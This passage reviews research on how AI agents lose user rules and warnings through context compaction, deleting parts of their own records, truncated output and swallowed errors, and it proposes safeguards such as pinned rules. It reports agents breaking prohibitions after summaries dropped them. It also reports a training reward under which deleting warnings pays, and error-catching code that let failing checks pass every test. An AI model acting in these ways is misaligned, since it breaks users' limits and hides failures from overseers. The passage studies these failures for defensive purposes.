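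In 44 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents, the summaries kept 81% of the 269 constraints that users had stated. They dropped only 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could do or change.

An overall loss of 19% is far below the 83% that Wang and colleagues report for the summarisers in their main tests. Their tests were harder because they used mostly small or older models and usually placed the rule in the first message of a 100,000-token record, which they often assembled from separate conversations. The real sessions are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

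In the work by Salle and colleagues, losing a rule didn't clearly make agents more likely to break it. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%). In the program-rebuilding tasks, the violation rates between one compaction and the next were 0.6% for dropped rules and 0.3% for kept ones. Both differences could be due to chance. If the difference in the real sessions is not, dropping constraints caused only two or three extra violations among 269. Compaction also can't explain most of the violations by Opus 4.6, since in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction.

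Chen found a much larger effect because every session in that study ended with a request that broke the rule. In ordinary work, about half of the dropped rules never came up again. Losing those rules did no harm, just as covering the robot's camera does no harm in the 98% of crossings when the aisle is empty.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

A scaffold can keep a rule by storing it separately and inserting it word for word after every compaction, which Chen calls constraint pinning. This adds about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token record, and it reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests that resembled prohibited ones when the rule was pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full record.

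An agent on a long task can't always keep its full record, but it can usually keep a summary with the rule pinned to it. Compared with that, an ordinary summary that may drop the rule is observation-degrading, and the pinned rule takes up so little room that leaving it out has almost no benefit.

The scaffold also needs to recognise which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and add any rules to a list, which the scaffold attaches to the summary. The list contained 90–95% of the rules, while the summaries alone kept 1–12%. The researchers then asked a model to choose between an answer that followed the rule and one that didn't. The model chose correctly 93–96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, which is little better than guessing.

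This method reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a warning in a tool's output. In the spa booking described earlier, the agent could have opened a page or an email that mentioned the client's pregnancy, which nobody had phrased as a rule. A list of rules also has to be kept up to date, for example if the user approves the deletions an hour later.

Many scaffolds never summarise the system message, which holds the agent's standing instructions. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no violations when the rule was in that message, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in an ordinary user message. Emphasis helped less. With one summariser that Wang and colleagues tested, calling the rule an important constraint increased the share of rules that survived from 24% to 38%.

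### Ordinary work that fills the window

The scaffold usually triggers compaction, but the agent's actions determine how soon it happens. This is the closest parallel to lifting the crate. The agent reads something because it helps with the task, and the loss comes later as a side effect.

Suppose an inbox contains 500 emails of 400 tokens each, and the scaffold compacts the agent's context into a summary at 100,000 tokens. Reading every email takes 200,000 tokens and triggers compaction, perhaps more than once. Listing the senders and subject lines at 20 tokens per email takes 10,000 tokens and doesn't trigger it. If summaries tend to drop the user's rule, an agent that reads every email is more likely to lose the rule than one that reads only the list, though it learns more about the emails. An agent could read the list first and open only the emails it is unsure about.

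A single action can make a language agent lose rules and warnings. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) describes a debugging session in which one search of a web page returned almost 2.5 million characters.

Some models fill the context window much more often than others. In tests by Salle and colleagues, with compaction at 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 28 compactions per run, Claude Opus 4.6 about 5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 1. The GPT-5.3-Codex figure was high partly because the model kept repeating checks and rereading files in some very long runs. Gemini took about half as many steps as the other models, and its typical tool output was 26 characters, compared with 918 for Opus.

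It is unclear whether compacting earlier would help. Wang and colleagues found that some summaries of 10,000-token records kept about 90% of the rules, far more than summaries of longer records did. But compacting earlier also means compacting more often, and in Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. None of these experiments tested whether agents read less in order to protect a rule.

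### Agents that edit their own record

Some agents select what to delete from their own record. In *Memory as Action*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to do this. At any step, the model can delete parts of its record and write a note to replace them. It answered more questions correctly than a model about 16 times its size, with roughly half as much text in its context window.

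The reward in training was 1 for completing the task, −0.1 for exceeding a limit on steps or on the length of the record, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't account for hazards that don't affect the task. Deleting a warning can increase the expected reward even when the warning helps the agent complete the task. Suppose the agent fails 1 task in 1000 without the warning, but keeping it raises the chance of exceeding a limit by one percentage point. Deleting the warning then lowers the expected reward by 0.001, while keeping it lowers the reward by 0.011. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may delete information that becomes relevant later, and that it can't recover the original.

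Newer models can manage their records without special training. In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tools for summarising the record and for replacing individual tool outputs with short notes. The models also received one paragraph of guidance, which required them to preserve facts from the user and standing instructions. They worked through sessions of more than 100 turns that mixed programming tasks with facts to remember and rules to follow. Claude Opus 5.5 summarised its record three or four times per session, and GPT-6.1 Sol about eight times.

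All but one of the models followed the rules in more than 99% of their replies. The exception, Muse Wonder, followed them in 83% of its replies, and in 78% when it couldn't edit its record, so its own deletions were not the main cause of its lapses. In a harder set of sessions, the models followed the rules in 80–99% of replies. When Opus and Sol worked in commercial scaffolds, some of which compacted the record automatically, they followed the rules in every reply of the ordinary sessions.

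This is the best evidence that losing rules may be less of a problem with current models. But the rules concerned the format of replies, such as ending each one with a certain line. Each time an agent follows such a rule, it leaves a reminder in its recent record, which doesn't happen when it obeys a rule against deleting emails. A more relevant test would give these models a prohibition early in a session and tempt them to break it 100 turns later.

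Deleting something the agent can find again is less serious. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) deleted random parts of coding agents' records in 8,400 runs and compared these with 1,000 runs without deletions. In half of the settings they left the two most recent turns intact, and in the other half they deleted content immediately. The agents solved significantly fewer tasks in only 5 of 42 comparisons when recent turns were left intact, but in 19 when content was deleted immediately.

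The agents made up for the losses by rereading files, and they reread deleted outputs 1.5 to 5 times as often as outputs still in their record. This extra work removed the savings that are a common reason for deleting text. Many providers charge less for text that is unchanged since the previous call, and deletion shortens the unchanged part. With this discount included, deletion did not have a lower estimated cost than keeping everything in any of the 42 delayed comparisons.

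Coding agents can recover in this way because the files are still there and the task leads back to them. A user's rule may exist only in the deleted text, and an agent that has forgotten a warning has no reason to look for it. The deletions were also random, so the results don't show what an agent would choose to delete.

Franke's system makes deletion reversible. The agent can replace a tool output with a note, while the system archives the exact original so the agent can retrieve it later. The agent can't remove the user's messages, which protects rules much as pinning does. In one debugging session, the agent replaced 2.2 million characters of output with fewer than 10,000 characters of notes, and the estimated cost fell from $4.38 to between $1.28 and $1.44. Both this agent and one that kept everything fixed the main fault. However, each approach was tested in only one session, and another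 task showed no saving.

The agent never retrieved anything from the archive in that session. A warning in the archive can still be recovered, but the agent will retrieve it only if the note gives it a reason to. Salle and colleagues similarly saved the whole record to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Scores did not improve, and for GPT-5.3-Codex on the research papers they fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

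### Truncated output and swallowed errors

An agent can also keep a warning from entering its record. When it runs a command, it can discard the error messages or display only the last 20 lines of output. When it edits a program, it can delete a line that writes to a log, or add code that catches an error and carries on, which programmers call swallowing the error. Removing a log has the widest effect because it hides later problems from everyone who runs the program.

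Programmers do all these things for good reasons. A test run may print thousands of lines, and displaying them all could trigger a compaction that drops a rule, while displaying only the last lines could hide warnings. An agent can avoid both losses by saving the full output to a file and displaying the last lines with a count of errors and warnings. Displaying the last lines alone is observation-degrading compared with this.

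An experiment by Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues gives some idea of how much damage partial output can do. The table shows how many of 100 tasks one of their agents solved when it kept only part of the output. It solved about 75 when it kept everything.

| What the researchers deleted | Deleted after two turns | Deleted immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tool outputs, each in full | 72 | 73 |
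| Half of the tokens in every output | 70 | 29 |
| Three-quarters of the outputs, each in full | 70 | 66 |
| Three-quarters of the tokens in every output | 67 | 5 |

The agent could fetch an output again if it was completely missing, but when it saw only fragments, it sometimes concluded that the file was corrupt and tried to repair it. Real tools usually cut off one end of an output instead of removing random tokens, so ordinary truncation may have a much smaller effect.

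*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes how errors disappear in a working personal assistant built around OpenClaw, with about 40 scheduled jobs. Between April and June 2026, the assistant had 22 failures that initially triggered no useful alert. In five of them, the software suppressed an error or removed the information that explained it. For example, an evening digest failed on two consecutive days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because a provider's free quota had run out. The provider's response gave this cause, but the information was lost as the error passed through three layers of software.

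In another case, a tool for editing many files at once added checks to eight scripts but left out a line the checks needed. The checks failed in all eight scripts, but other code caught the errors and skipped the checks, and every test still passed.

A system can also mistake the absence of an error for a sign that nothing is wrong. In Wu's system, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days. The diagnostic tools also lacked permission to read the drive, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. Wu therefore changed the tools to report when the operating system had refused access. The robot would similarly need to distinguish a camera that has nothing to report from an alarm that is missing.

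Language models can make such failures harder to notice. In one of Wu's cases, error messages ended up in a file meant to give a model research notes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user. People discovered about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output.

Most of these errors were lost in the software around the models, not hidden by commands the agents chose. Wu also studied a single system and included only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time, so the numbers don't measure how common such failures are. None of the studies described here, including Wu's, reports how often agents suppress their own error output. Researchers could estimate this from existing logs by finding commands that discard errors or cut off output, then rerunning them in a copy of the environment with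 all output visible. The important figure would be how often the hidden text contained a warning that would have changed the agent's next action.
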